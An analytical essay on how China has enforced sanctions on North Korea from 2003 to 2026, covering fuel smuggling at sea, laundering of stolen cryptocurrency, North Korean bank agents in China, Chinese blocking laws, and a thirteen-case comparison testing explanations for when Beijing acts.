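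In such a transfer, a tanker meets a North Korean ship in open water and pumps its cargo across, so the fuel reaches North Korea without appearing in any country's export figures. North Korea exports coal by the same method. The panel was investigating more than 50 ships and 160 companies connected with the trade. Its most elaborate example was the *Yuk Tung*, a tanker that the UN had barred from all ports on 30 March. From May it broadcast a false identity in the East China Sea, using the registration number of a ship anchored off West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away. The panel also traced a single illegal transfer of 57,623 barrels of fuel, worth $5.7 million, which was more than a tenth of what North Korea could legally import in a year.

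The United States counted at least 89 deliveries of such fuel to North Korean ports between 1 January and 30 May 2018, and another 59 by 18 August. The monthly rate rose by roughly a quarter, from about 18 to about 22. But deliveries were already frequent in the months that included Kim's visit, so the visit cannot have started them.

The deliveries set off a dispute at the UN. The United States said that North Korea had passed its annual limit of 500,000 barrels, which would have obliged every country to stop selling. Russia answered that the American estimates were not proof and that officially reported sales were still below the limit. The panel said it lacked definitive evidence. Niu reports that China and Russia also raised the question of how to convert tonnes into barrels. Until the committee agreed on a conversion rate, it could not declare the limit reached.

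These findings show that evasion grew in 2018, some of it in waters near China, but they are much weaker evidence that Beijing decided to allow it. The panel blamed countries that register ships without supervising them, and banks, insurers and oil traders that failed to check their customers. American and Singaporean banks had handled the payments for the 57,623 barrels. China also agreed to new UN listings on 30 March, two days after Kim left. The committee, which acts only by consensus, listed 27 ships and 21 companies, mostly for fuel transfers.

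Niu gives some support to both views. He notes growing allegations that China ignored smuggling near its coast. He also says China objected when the panel wanted to publish evidence such as satellite photographs of North Korean ships passing coal to Chinese-flagged ones. But he describes China checking ship registers, port records and logbooks to answer the panel's questions.

If Beijing did relax enforcement, Kim's visit was only one of several possible reasons. North Korea had stopped testing missiles after November 2017 and was negotiating with the United States, which made pressure seem less urgent. From July 2018 the United States was also imposing tariffs on Chinese goods.

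### Enforcement or falling demand

China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by more than 90% between 2016 and 2018. The evidence favours enforcement of China's import bans, rather than weaker demand, as the cause. China's total coal imports rose in both 2017 and 2018, so its buyers still wanted foreign coal. The fall was also too steep for an ordinary slump, and most of the trade had been in goods that China banned.

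The fall in China's exports is harder to interpret. The ban on machinery, metals and vehicles accounts for part of it. North Korea's demand for Chinese goods also fell, largely because the import bans had taken away most of its earnings from China. The delay fits this explanation, because North Korea went on buying through 2017, when its sales had already dropped by a third, and cut back the following year, perhaps once it had run down its reserves. Separating the two causes would require data on goods that China never banned, such as food. If sales of those fell as well, a shortage of money was probably the reason.

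Both conclusions rest on recorded trade, so the ship-to-ship transfers are a reason for caution. North Korean coal that changed ships at sea and entered China under false papers would count in Chinese statistics as an import from another country. The customs figures therefore show that the bans stopped officially declared trade, but they overstate how much trade stopped overall.

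## Chinese responses to North Korean financial agents and launderers, 2019 to 2026

The American cases of 2017 mostly concerned companies, but from 2020 they increasingly named individuals, both Chinese brokers who converted stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money and North Korean bankers who lived in Chinese cities. UN rules applied to some of them. Resolution 2397 required states to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, and Resolution 2321 of November 2016 obliges a state to expel anyone it determines to be working for a North Korean bank. Each state makes that determination itself, so a government that never does so has no obligation under Resolution 2321 to expel anyone.

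### Two Chinese launderers, March 2020

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send over the internet without a bank. A thief can move it across borders in minutes, but to spend it he usually needs someone with bank accounts to exchange it for dollars or yuan.

On 2 March 2020 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two Chinese citizens, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, who allegedly provided this service. North Korean hackers had stolen about $250 million from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2018, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency* alleges that the two men laundered more than $100 million of it. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie, they moved the money through accounts at nine Chinese banks between July 2018 and April 2019. The Treasury sanctioned both men the same day, and its *Treasury Sanctions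 Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group* (2020) links the theft to the Lazarus Group, the department's name for a North Korean state hacking organisation.

Chinese police were better placed than the FBI to pursue this case, since the suspects were Chinese and the banks were under Chinese supervision. They also didn't need to recognise American sanctions to do so. The US charges were money laundering and running an unlicensed money transfer business. The Chinese offence of illegal business operations is a close equivalent of the second charge, and Article 312 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who knowingly hides the proceeds of a crime.

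No Chinese case against either man is publicly known. *2 Chinese nationals charged with laundering $100 million in cryptocurrency*, an announcement by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), credits South Korean police with assistance and a parallel investigation, and otherwise credits only American agencies. There are no reports that US prosecutors took the evidence to Beijing before unsealing the charges, as they reportedly did in the Dandong Hongxiang case in August 2016. The Chinese authorities may therefore have learned the details only when the charges became public. That would explain why they did not act first, but their lack of visible action since then would remain unexplained.

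### The Foreign Trade Bank's agents

On 28 May 2020 prosecutors in Washington unsealed charges against 28 North Koreans and five Chinese citizens accused of working for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the defendants had allegedly used more than 250 front companies to hide $2.5 billion in payments. Some defendants had moved abroad to run covert branches of the bank, including in the Chinese cities of Shenyang, Beijing and Zhuhai. Each branch opened front companies and worked with local facilitators, who bought goods and paid for them in dollars. When a bank or government exposed one front company, the agents set up another.

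Sources differ on what the $2.5 billion was for. *U.S. Brings Charges Against North Korean Bank Officials* (Setzer, 2020) describes it as payments for the nuclear weapons programme. The Washington Times reports that, according to the indictment, the defendants bought products and services for the domestic economy. Both accounts could be true, because a state bank can put money it saves on ordinary imports towards weapons.

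In the Mingzheng case, China could have argued that the payments came before the UN listed the bank in August 2017. That defence would not have answered the 2020 indictment, which covered payments from 2013 to January 2020. It is unclear which of the payments after the listing went through China, since the bank also had branches in Russia, Thailand, Kuwait, Libya and Austria. But a covert branch in Shenyang after August 2017 would have breached UN sanctions even if it handled no dollar payments.

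The defendants' whereabouts were unknown when the indictment came out, and China is not known to have arrested or expelled any of them. The companies in the indictment included Dandong Kehua, which the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2017. American officials had used forfeiture suits in US courts to recover at least $63.5 million from the network in five years, about 2.5 per cent of the alleged total.

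### The American complaint of December 2020

In December 2020 Alex Wong, the State Department's deputy envoy for North Korea, accused China of knowingly letting North Korean agents stay. KSL's *U.S. accuses China of 'flagrant' North Korea violations, offers $5 million reward* reports that he put the numbers in China at no fewer than two dozen representatives connected with the weapons programmes and at least 20,000 North Korean workers. Wong also said that the United States had observed 555 shipments of banned goods to China by sea in the past year, 400 of them on ships flying the North Korean flag, and that the Chinese authorities had stopped none.

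Wong said that the United States had given China "ample actionable information" about the representatives' activities and that Beijing had chosen not to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *China lets North Korean weapons dealers and money launderers operate in country*. If so, American evidence was not enough to prompt a Chinese case in 2020, although it probably was in 2016. Wong did not publish the information, so outsiders cannot compare it with the emails and bank records in the Dandong Hongxiang case. He was also arguing for more pressure on Beijing when he made the claim.

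China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day. The Macau Daily Times' *Beijing denies weakening sanctions enforcement on North Korea* (2020) quotes its spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, as saying that China had "always earnestly implemented" the resolutions. She asked the Security Council to ease the sanctions for the sake of ordinary North Koreans suffering from the effects of the pandemic. Her reported remarks do not address the two dozen representatives.

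### Sim Hyon Sop

Sim Hyon Sop is the only agent about whom China is known to have given an answer. He had apparently moved to Dandong not long before the US Treasury sanctioned him in April 2023 as a representative of Kwangson Bank. Kitco (2023) reported that the Treasury also listed two traders: Wu Huihui in China, who had allegedly converted millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency stolen by the Lazarus Group, and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong, who had worked with Wu to send payments in exchange.

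US prosecutors have indicted Sim twice, once for conspiring with such traders to buy goods for North Korea with stolen funds, and once for conspiring with North Korean computer programmers who took remote jobs abroad under false identities. They describe him as an official of the Foreign Trade Bank, not of Kwangson. He may have changed jobs or worked for both banks. Which bank employed him makes little difference to China's obligations, because the UN had listed both by August 2017.

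The UN Panel of Experts addressed the case before its mandate ended. According to NK News, the panel cited a member state's claim that Sim had received over $24 million in laundered digital assets, and China denied that he had received or laundered such money within its borders.

The allegation comes from a single government that the panel did not name, so China was entitled to ask for proof. But China's reported denial does not address where Sim lived or whom he worked for, which Chinese immigration officers could have established in a day. It is much harder to prove that someone received a cryptocurrency payment in a particular country, because the payment is recorded on a ledger shared by computers in many countries. Sim's residence and employer are also the facts that matter under Resolution 2321, which requires expulsion because of a person's employer, whether or not he has laundered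 anything.

Sim evidently stayed in China, since OFAC still described him as based there in December 2024, 20 months after first listing him. That month it sanctioned two Chinese nationals, Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian, and a front company in the United Arab Emirates, and said that Sim had organised their network.

In June 2025 U.S. prosecutors sued to forfeit more than $7.74 million that they had frozen when they first indicted Sim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered* traces the money to the programmers, whose employers often paid them in stablecoins, cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The programmers split the money into small sums, moved it between cryptocurrencies and sent it on to Pyongyang, sometimes through Sim. The department does not explain how it froze the funds, but the companies that issue the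 main dollar stablecoins can disable individual holdings when a government asks them to. They can do this without the consent of a Chinese bank or ministry, whereas the United States could not reach the money that Tian and Li allegedly passed through nine Chinese banks.

Other bankers were in a similar position. In *Anthony Ruggiero Testimony*, Ruggiero (2025) told a US congressional commission about sanctioned North Korean bank representatives in China and Russia. One of them, Yu Pu Ung, worked for Tanchon Commercial Bank, which is also on the UN list. The Treasury called him a linchpin of North Korea's illicit finance and said he had helped fund the China-based representatives of its weapons organisations.

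### Procurement agents, July 2024

On 24 July 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six people and five companies based in China for buying parts for North Korea's missile and space programmes. Radio Free Asia's *US sanctions China-based individuals, entities over North Korea support* lists Chen Tianxin, Du Jiaxin, an electronics company in Beijing and another in Shenzhen among those sanctioned. The Treasury describes a method in which a company outside North Korea buys components from several suppliers, repacks them and ships them on, so that the manufacturers never learn who the customer is.

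Chinese law is stronger on exports than on finance. Customs investigators could have compared the shipments with China's lists of banned dual-use goods and established an offence without mentioning the United States. Yet there is no known Chinese investigation of any of the 11. The published account does not itemise the components, and if they were ordinary electronics that China's lists don't cover, the sellers may not have broken any Chinese export rule.

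### From the UN panel to a rival monitoring team

By then the UN Panel of Experts, which used to ask China about such cases, no longer existed. China abstained in the March 2024 vote in which Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, according to IBTimes UK's *Kim Jong Un Tours Chinese Bus Factory, Climbs Aboard*. Abstaining let Beijing avoid blame for ending the panel without having to defend it. The panel's last report had been awkward for both Russia and China. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), it found that North Korea had probably imported two or three times its annual allowance of refined fuel in the first nine months of 2023, and that the two countries had blocked a call by 55 states for action.

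Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who led the panel from May 2021 to April 2023, later accused China and Russia of obstructing its investigations and weakening its reports. NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* notes that he lost the post in a dispute over his role that set the Western permanent members against China and Russia. He may therefore hold a grievance, but his account agrees with earlier reports that China pressed the panel to remove embarrassing findings.

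In October 2024, 11 countries including the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the UN. China is not a member and has no duty to answer the team's questions. The Korea Economic Daily's *"4 trillion won" cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea* summarises a report in which the team found that North Korea had recently stolen about 4 trillion won (nearly $3 billion) in cryptocurrency, that brokers in China and Cambodia had helped to launder it, and that Pyongyang had used stolen assets to trade in goods under UN sanctions.

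The panel published China's replies alongside the accusations, even when the replies were unhelpful. The governments on the new team already favoured stricter enforcement, so Beijing can dismiss its findings as partisan. Allegations have continued since April 2024, but it has become harder to find out whether anyone in China investigated them.

In autumn 2026 the United States linked the largest recent theft, of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, to hackers backed by North Korea. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN relayed Pyongyang's denial on 3 November in *Senior DPRK official slams US for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). Its coverage is not a finding by the Chinese government, and no Chinese inquiry into where the money went is publicly known.

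### Laws on foreign evidence and foreign sanctions

China has meanwhile made it harder for its banks and companies to help the United States. The International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of October 2018 restricts evidence for foreign criminal cases but sets no penalty of its own. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company that hands data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases.

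Two other measures from 2021 deal with sanctions. One is a set of blocking rules that the Ministry of Commerce issued in January. If a foreign law stops a Chinese company from doing normal business with a third country, the company must tell the ministry within 30 days. If officials decide that the foreign law is unjustified, they can forbid anyone in China to obey it. A company can ask for an exemption, but if it obeys the law without one, it risks a fine and lawsuits from anyone who loses money as a result.

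The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets the government freeze the assets of people who help impose foreign sanctions on China, and refuse them visas. Article 12 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out "discriminatory" foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the targets sue violators.

Suppose a Chinese bank discovers that Wu Huihui, the trader sanctioned with Sim, is a customer. He can sue under Article 12 if the bank closes his account because he is on OFAC's list, but the bank risks American secondary sanctions if it keeps the account open. It can avoid both problems by finding its own reason to act, such as suspicious transfers that it should act on anyway under Chinese anti-money-laundering rules.

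On 2 May 2026 the ministry used these powers to ban compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. Global Times' *FM spokesperson responds to Rubio's threat to impose secondary sanctions* (2026) reports that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, then threatened secondary sanctions on anyone who did not comply with the US sanctions. In September the ministry repeated its objection to secondary sanctions and to any sanctions without UN authorisation, according to CGTN's *Ministry of Commerce* (2026).

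This objection is weaker for North Korea, because the UN has authorised extensive sanctions and China voted for them. The blocking rules protect "normal" trade, and officials could hardly describe a payment for Kwangson Bank as normal. China is not known to have issued a similar order for a company accused of helping North Korea, and doing so would require the ministry to vouch for the company's business.

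The laws partly explain why American prosecutors cannot get everything they seek from Chinese banks. But they do not prevent Chinese police from opening their own case, so they do not explain why the police have not pursued the named agents. The two measures on sanctions also came too late to have influenced the response to the 2020 indictments.

A newer rule could help the police. Since 15 September 2026, the authorities have been able to bar citizens from leaving China for breaking export controls or technology trade rules in a way that endangers national or technological security. The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *Sanctions Update* (2026), presents the rule as part of an effort to keep Chinese technology in the country. In principle, it could also apply to someone who had sold missile parts to North Korea.

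### The squeeze on North Koreans in 2024 and 2025

According to South Korean press reports from 2024 and 2025, China acted for a time against North Koreans on its soil. The Turkish broadcaster TRT relays the main account, from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, in a Russian-language article. China had reportedly frozen the bank accounts of several North Korean companies, stopped North Koreans from registering new companies and restricted long-term visas. Officials in Dandong had gathered workers with expired papers or no visa and sent them home. Customs there had temporarily stopped clearing cargo from late October 2024, citing breaches of sanctions. The newspaper's sources attributed the measures to China's irritation at North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, which by then included sending troops to fight against Ukraine.

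The newspaper did not name its sources or the companies whose accounts were frozen. JoongAng's English-language edition was also the source of the unconfirmed report that police had detained Ma Xiaohong in August 2016. The Chinese authorities are not known to have confirmed any of the measures. But the customs report gives a place and a date, and a halt at the busiest crossing on the border would have been difficult to invent, since hundreds of traders would have known whether it happened.

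Chinese trade data only weakly support the claim of a halt in the last two months of 2024. Trade with North Korea fell by 5 per cent that year, to $2.18 billion. A halt could have contributed to the fall, but so could many other things. Trade rose by about a quarter in 2025, to $2.74 billion, so any squeeze on goods was either mild or short.

The suggested motive is more credible than some of the details. *Imbalanced Partnerships* (Masuda, Yamazoe and Asami, 2025), a study by a Japanese defence ministry institute, argues that Beijing sees the closeness between Moscow and Pyongyang as a threat to stability in north-east Asia, but that China's "traditional friendship" with the North remained largely intact, especially in trade. A government in that position might well choose measures that annoyed Pyongyang and were easy to reverse.

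China also had ordinary legal grounds for removing North Koreans, since the deadline for sending workers home had passed in December 2019 and overstaying a visa is an offence in any country. If the reports are right, China could find and remove North Koreans when it wanted to, and did so without being prompted by an American indictment or a new UN resolution. But the reported measures affected workers and North Korean companies. None of the reports mentions Sim, and no Chinese facilitator is known to have lost an account or gone to prison.

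### China and North Korea in 2026

Relations had recovered by 2026. Kim Jong Un attended a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 and met Xi there, and Xi made a state visit to Pyongyang in June 2026. Dandong's second bridge, the New Yalu Bridge, opened on 15 October, and Kim crossed it later that month for a day trip to the city.

Wang Huning, China's fourth-ranked leader, took Kim to a bus factory. China has banned vehicle exports to North Korea since January 2018. As IBTimes UK points out, a factory tour breaks no rule, and Kim may have just wanted to see the production line. But recent visitors told Reuters that Chinese cars had become ubiquitous in Pyongyang, according to The Straits Times. The cars could have come through Russia or been smuggled in, so the sightings do not prove that Chinese customs let them through.

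Kim returned on 1 December. It was his seventh trip to China as leader, according to AP's *North Korean leader Kim Jong Un arrives in Beijing* (2026), and AsiaOne's *Hosting Kim for first state visit, Xi urges deeper China-North Korea ties* (2026) described it as the first state visit by a North Korean leader in more than four decades. Xi promised stable trade and told Kim that their governments should carry out their agreements and develop cross-border infrastructure.

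According to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026), Chinese and North Korean state media left North Korea's nuclear programme out of their accounts of the talks. In 2016, People's Daily had openly reported China's rebuke of North Korea over a nuclear test.

Experts quoted in KBIA's *Xi gives North Korea's Kim lavish welcome in Beijing, pledges closer ties* (2026) think Kim wants more Chinese business in case the war in Ukraine ends and Russia needs him less. They think Xi wants influence over Kim to use in dealing with President Trump, who hopes to resume talks with North Korea. Arresting North Korean bankers in Dandong would conflict with both aims.

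Trade has grown with the diplomacy. China sold North Korea nearly $2 billion of goods in the first ten months of 2026, including 47,900 tonnes of wheat flour, an increase of 11.3 per cent from a year earlier. If trade continued at the same pace, total trade for the year would be about $3 billion, above the $2.79 billion of 2019, the last year before the pandemic, but well below the $5.06 billion of 2017, when China was still introducing its bans. Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told Reuters that large joint projects would remain difficult without relief from sanctions.

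## The conditions under which Beijing has acted

The United States and the UN have named dozens of Chinese companies, Chinese brokers and North Korean bankers since 2005. As far as outsiders know, only the Dandong Hongxiang case led to a publicly announced criminal investigation on the Chinese mainland. In the other cases, the authorities issued an administrative order, a bank quietly stopped serving a customer, officials denied the allegation, or there was no known response.

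*A Plum for a Peach* (2026), a study of China's policy towards the North Korean nuclear programme, describes two further cases in which Beijing acted. In autumn 2003 China acted on an American intelligence tip and stopped a rail shipment of chemicals that North Korea could have used to extract plutonium. In late October 2006, weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test, large Chinese state-owned banks reportedly cut off financial transactions with the country.

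### Thirteen cases compared

The table shows each condition as it stood just before China responded or, if it did not, when the United States named the target.

- Evidence: "yes" if a foreign government or the UN published details of particular transactions or shipments, or if officials say they gave China such details. "Names only" means that the public record gives names, totals or a general method.
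- Bank threat: "direct" if an American measure was aimed at a Chinese bank (Macau included) over the same dealings. "General" means that any foreign bank serving the target, or North Korean trade as a whole, risked American penalties. The code records that a threat existed, not that bankers believed it.
- Recent test: "yes" if, in the previous 12 months, North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon and China had voted for new UN sanctions.
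- Target: who owned or employed it. A private target is "backed" if its owner held public office or had known official support.
- Domestic ground: "breach" if the allegations, if true, would break Chinese or Macau law without any reference to American sanctions. The column also notes any domestic political reason to act.
- Work with US: "yes" if the two governments had publicly worked together on North Korea in the previous year.
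- Rebuke: "yes" if, in the previous year, China had publicly criticised North Korea or backed a formal international measure against it.
- Response: a "public criminal investigation" is one that police or prosecutors announce. An "administrative order" is an official freeze, closure, expulsion or blocked shipment without a criminal case. "Quiet bank action" means that a bank ends its dealings and no authority publishes an order. A "denial" disputes the facts or the breach, so an objection to American jurisdiction does not count as one.

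| Case | Evidence | Bank threat | Recent test | Target | Domestic ground | Work with US | Rebuke | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical shipment, 2003 | Yes | None | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Administrative order |
| Banco Delta Asia, 2005 | Names only | Direct | No | Private, backing unknown | Breach; bank run | Yes | Unknown | Administrative order (Macau) |
| State banks' cut-off, 2006 | Unknown | General | Yes | North Korean state | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Quiet bank action |
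| Launcher vehicles, 2012 | Yes | None | No | Chinese state | None, according to China | Yes | Unknown | Denial |
| Foreign Trade Bank account, 2013 | Unknown | General | Yes | North Korean state | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Quiet bank action |
| Dandong Hongxiang, 2016 | Yes | General | Yes | Private, backed | Breach; vote-buying purge | Yes | Yes | Public criminal investigation |
| Six firms, 2017 | Yes for two, names only for four | General; direct for one | Yes | Mostly private, backing unknown | Breach for two | Yes | Yes | Nothing known |
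| Joint ventures, 2017 | No | General | Yes | Mixed | None | Yes | Yes | Administrative order |
| Tian and Li, 2020 | Yes | General | No | Private, backing unknown | Breach | No | No | Nothing known |
| Foreign Trade Bank agents, 2020 | Yes | General | No | Mostly North Korean state | Breach | No | No | Nothing known |
| Sim Hyon Sop, 2023 | Yes | General | No | North Korean state | Breach | No | No | Denial |
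| Procurement network, 2024 | Names only | General | No | Private, backing unknown | Unknown | No | No | Nothing known |
| North Korean residents, 2024 | Unknown | General | No | North Korean state and workers | Breach | No | No | Administrative order (reported) |

Some of these codes are open to dispute. The "yes" for evidence against Dandong Hongxiang depends on unnamed American officials. The extent of Ma Xiaohong's political protection is also debatable. She lost her seat in the provincial legislature that month, but she still held it when the authorities froze her investment about two weeks earlier. In June her group had received a rare oil import licence. The Los Angeles Times' *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the ‘gloves are off’* quotes a former driver for her company as saying that she "had a special connection with the Chinese government".

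Ma's protection may already have been weakening. Cathcart and Green write in *Xi's Belt* that Liaoning got a whole new group of provincial officials in the second half of 2015, and that cross-border business had traditionally depended on personal networks. No source identifies Ma's patrons, but if they were among the officials who left, she was more exposed than her licence and her seat suggest.

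### What the other cases lacked

The six firms of 2017 are the closest comparison to Dandong Hongxiang. They worked in the same province and trade. In both cases, North Korea had recently tested a nuclear weapon and China was voting for sanctions alongside the United States. The cases differ in three main ways.

One condition is advance notice. American prosecutors reportedly took their evidence to Beijing before making their accusations public in 2016, but are not known to have done so in 2017. Once the accusations were public, a Chinese investigation would have looked as if Beijing were obeying an American court.

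Another condition is the UN listing of Kwangson Bank in March 2016. The bank's connection with Ma's group was public knowledge in China. According to the South China Morning Post's *China opposes ‘long arm jurisdiction’, says Beijing after US action* (2016), the government-run company register showed the bank and Dandong Hongxiang as joint owners of a warehousing company that Ma set up in 2010. Kwangson had put in 9.8 million yuan and Dandong Hongxiang 10.2 million. The company came off the register in April 2015, eleven months before the UN listing.

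Chinese officials could therefore have looked up the partnership at any time in those five years, when only the United States had listed the bank, but no action against the partnership is known. The prosecutors' visit may have mattered because they had proof of particular payments, because they were about to publish, or because the UN had by then banned dealings with the bank. It cannot have mattered for revealing the connection. The UN listing does not fully account for the difference between the two years, since the US Treasury alleged that Bank of Dandong also had customers on the UN list.

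The third difference is that none of the six firms is known to have been involved in the vote-buying scandal. In 2017, China could also use its trade bans as a substitute for prosecution.

Fewer of the conditions held for the agents named after 2019. North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon since September 2017, and China was neither working publicly with Washington on the issue nor criticising Pyongyang. Lack of evidence was not the main obstacle, since the indictment of Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, for example, was public. Arresting the North Korean bankers posed a further difficulty because they worked for a foreign state. Pyongyang could hardly treat the arrest of a Foreign Trade Bank official as a purely Chinese matter, as it could the arrest of a Dandong trader.

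In 2003, unlike in these later cases, an American tip was enough for Beijing to stop the train, without a nuclear test, UN sanctions or a known threat to any bank. According to the American envoy Alex Wong, evidence shared privately brought no response in 2020. Such evidence may therefore work only when the two governments are cooperating. However, stopping one shipment is much easier, politically and legally, than investigating a well-known company or expelling a banker.

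### Bargaining with Washington

*A Plum for a Peach* argues that China restrains North Korea when Beijing feels reassured about American policy on Taiwan, and shelters it otherwise. Reassurance here means that Washington opposes any unilateral change by Beijing or Taipei, keeps its ties with Taiwan unofficial and supports a peaceful settlement. The study assesses this by American statements, arms sales and high-level visits. It assesses China's cooperation by whom Beijing blames, how it votes on and enforces sanctions, whom it sends to Pyongyang and whether it supports joint diplomacy.

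The best evidence that Beijing links its help on North Korea to Taiwan comes from Chinese officials. In 2005 a vice foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, said that Beijing saw the two issues as linked and was helping more on North Korea partly to gain American support on Taiwan. Years later, when Seoul asked Beijing to put more pressure on Pyongyang, a very senior Chinese official replied that South Korea must "stop talking about Taiwan", according to a former South Korean diplomat.

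Several dates fit the argument. In April 2017 President Trump publicly refused a second call with Taiwan's president because Xi Jinping was helping him with North Korea, and China later backed harsher sanctions than it ever had before. In 2018 a new American law made official visits to Taiwan easier, and Wong himself went to Taipei in March, the same month Kim Jong Un first visited Beijing. In May 2022 China vetoed sanctions on North Korea for the first time, three days after President Biden said the United States would defend Taiwan.

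Others describe a broader bargain. Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, argues that China uses North Korea as leverage in its rivalry with the United States and decides for itself how strictly to enforce sanctions, especially at the border. A Korea Times columnist wrote in 2019 that China felt cheated when Trump did not ease the trade dispute in return for its cooperation. The Taiwan study rejects the trade explanation because Chinese support for the North peaked in 2022, after the trade war had levelled off. That is a reasonable objection for 2022, but the disputes over trade and Taiwan worsened together in 2018, so the looser enforcement that year cannot show which mattered more.

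The six firms of 2017 fit this account badly, because no investigation of them is known even though China was cooperating more than at any other time. The study also needs a second factor, the leadership succession in North Korea, to explain why China was lenient from 2009 to 2012, when the Taiwan Strait was calm. A bargain over Taiwan explains at most how strict China was in a given year, not which company the police chose.

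### Pressure on Pyongyang

Another view is that enforcement targets North Korea itself. According to an analysis published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, China uses sanctions to signal displeasure without pushing the North towards collapse. China also appears to steer all trade with the North, legal and illegal, into routes it can watch and cut off at will. If this view is right, China's measures should follow some act of defiance, hurt North Korea and be easy to reverse.

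The bank cut-offs of 2006 and 2013 fit that description, and so does the reported squeeze on North Korean residents in 2024. Discussing new American sanctions, John Delury, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, told Alabama Public Radio (2016) that each new nuclear test "spurs this kind of scramble to do something". The freeze on Ma's investment, however, came a week before the September test.

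The Dandong Hongxiang case does not fit this account well. Beijing could have punished Pyongyang by closing a payment channel, without a public criminal case against a Chinese citizen. Distrust between the two governments also does not reliably lead to enforcement. *The China-North Korea Strategic Rift* (Frohman, Rafaelof and Dale-Huang, 2022), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes deep suspicion after 2018. In August 2021, for example, North Korea turned down nearly three million doses of a Chinese vaccine. The paper argues that China nevertheless increased legal and illegal trade, partly from fear that the North would move closer to Washington.

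In *Trump power*, Inhan Kim, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, uses principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets a reluctant second party to do a job. He argues that China began to enforce sanctions strictly in early 2017, when it needed to discipline North Korea, by then a de facto nuclear power, and the Trump administration was pushing harder. In his view, China took no meaningful action before the end of the Obama administration. That is defensible for trade as a whole, but the Liaoning police announced their investigation of Dandong Hongxiang four months before Obama left office.

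### Protecting the banks

Fear of losing access to dollars explains what Chinese banks did in 2006 and 2013 better than it explains what police did in 2016. If that fear drives Chinese behavior, banks with international business will drop North Korean customers after an American threat, and Beijing will sacrifice a small company to protect those banks. The Chinese scholar Cheng Xiaohe expected something similar in 2016.

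The United States kept up its threat against foreign banks. In a February 2018 memorandum, the law firm Davis Polk quoted the Treasury official Sigal Mandelker as "resolved" to act against those that became conduits for illicit activity. But a general threat was present in every case from 2016 onwards, so it cannot explain why China investigated Dandong Hongxiang and not the companies in later cases.

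China announced its suspension of coal imports on 18 February 2017. An article in The Cipher Brief links the suspension to a warning from the US Secretary of State, Rex Tillerson, that Washington was considering new sanctions on Chinese banks, but he gave that warning in March, too late to have prompted the decision. China may have expected such a warning.

Bank of Dandong fits this theory worst. Washington cut it off from the American financial system, a far more serious step than a warning, yet there is no known Chinese investigation of the bank or its customers. Perhaps Beijing cared only about protecting its large banks. If so, the theory explains why banks close accounts but gives little reason to expect prosecutions.

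### Politics in Liaoning

The historian Adam Cathcart of the University of Leeds gives the main account based on provincial politics. In The Diplomat's *Unraveling China-North Korea Relations* (2016), he suggested that the purge of Liaoning's legislators had left Ma "perhaps, already expendable". In *Targeting Northeastern Tigers* (2017), he called her case a "seemingly rare intersection" of UN sanctions enforcement with the anti-corruption campaign. He thought Xi might have found a formula for investigating more officials near the border.

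Choi, a South China Morning Post reporter, wrote that the purge expelled 45 of Liaoning's roughly 100 members of the national legislature, most of them prominent businesspeople. Analysts quoted in *China's crackdown on 'vote-buying' likely the result of factional warfare* (2016) saw it as an attack by one Communist Party faction on another. The purge caught so many businesspeople that it cannot by itself explain why investigators chose Ma's company.

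Later purges suggest that a purge is not enough to bring about cases against North Korean facilitators. China opened 294 cases against customs officials in 2022 alone, according to Sino-NK's *The Long Crane of the Law* (2025), and by November 2025 the authorities were investigating a former head of customs in Dalian, Liaoning's main port. A former riot police commander has been Dandong's Party chief since 2024, according to Sino-NK's *Liaoning Leadership* (2025). None of this is known to have led to a case against a North Korean facilitator. The evidence is limited, because investigators who pursue a bribed official may not pursue the trader who bribed him, or may do so without mentioning North Korea.

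### Policing a busy border

China may also fail to act because it cannot watch everyone. *China’s Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea* argues that diplomats in New York, ministries in Beijing and border provinces have different interests and can pursue them after China has voted for a resolution. Provincial officials care about trade and migrants. The article cites a 2012 study in which firms with fewer than 100 employees and less than $12 million in revenue did most of the cross-border trade. A speaker in a Harvard Kennedy School interview pointed out that tighter controls can also encourage smuggling.

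The same article contains evidence against this view. Local governments helped organise a trade fair in Dandong in October 2014, and several participating companies had appeared in reports by the UN Panel of Experts, so the authorities did not need to search for them. Customs officers could also be very strict when ordered to be. The Korea Times columnist recalled that Dandong customs once turned back garments because their zippers were metal. The inspectors did not check which metal, so the story also suggests that they found it easier to stop everything than to tell banned goods from permitted ones.

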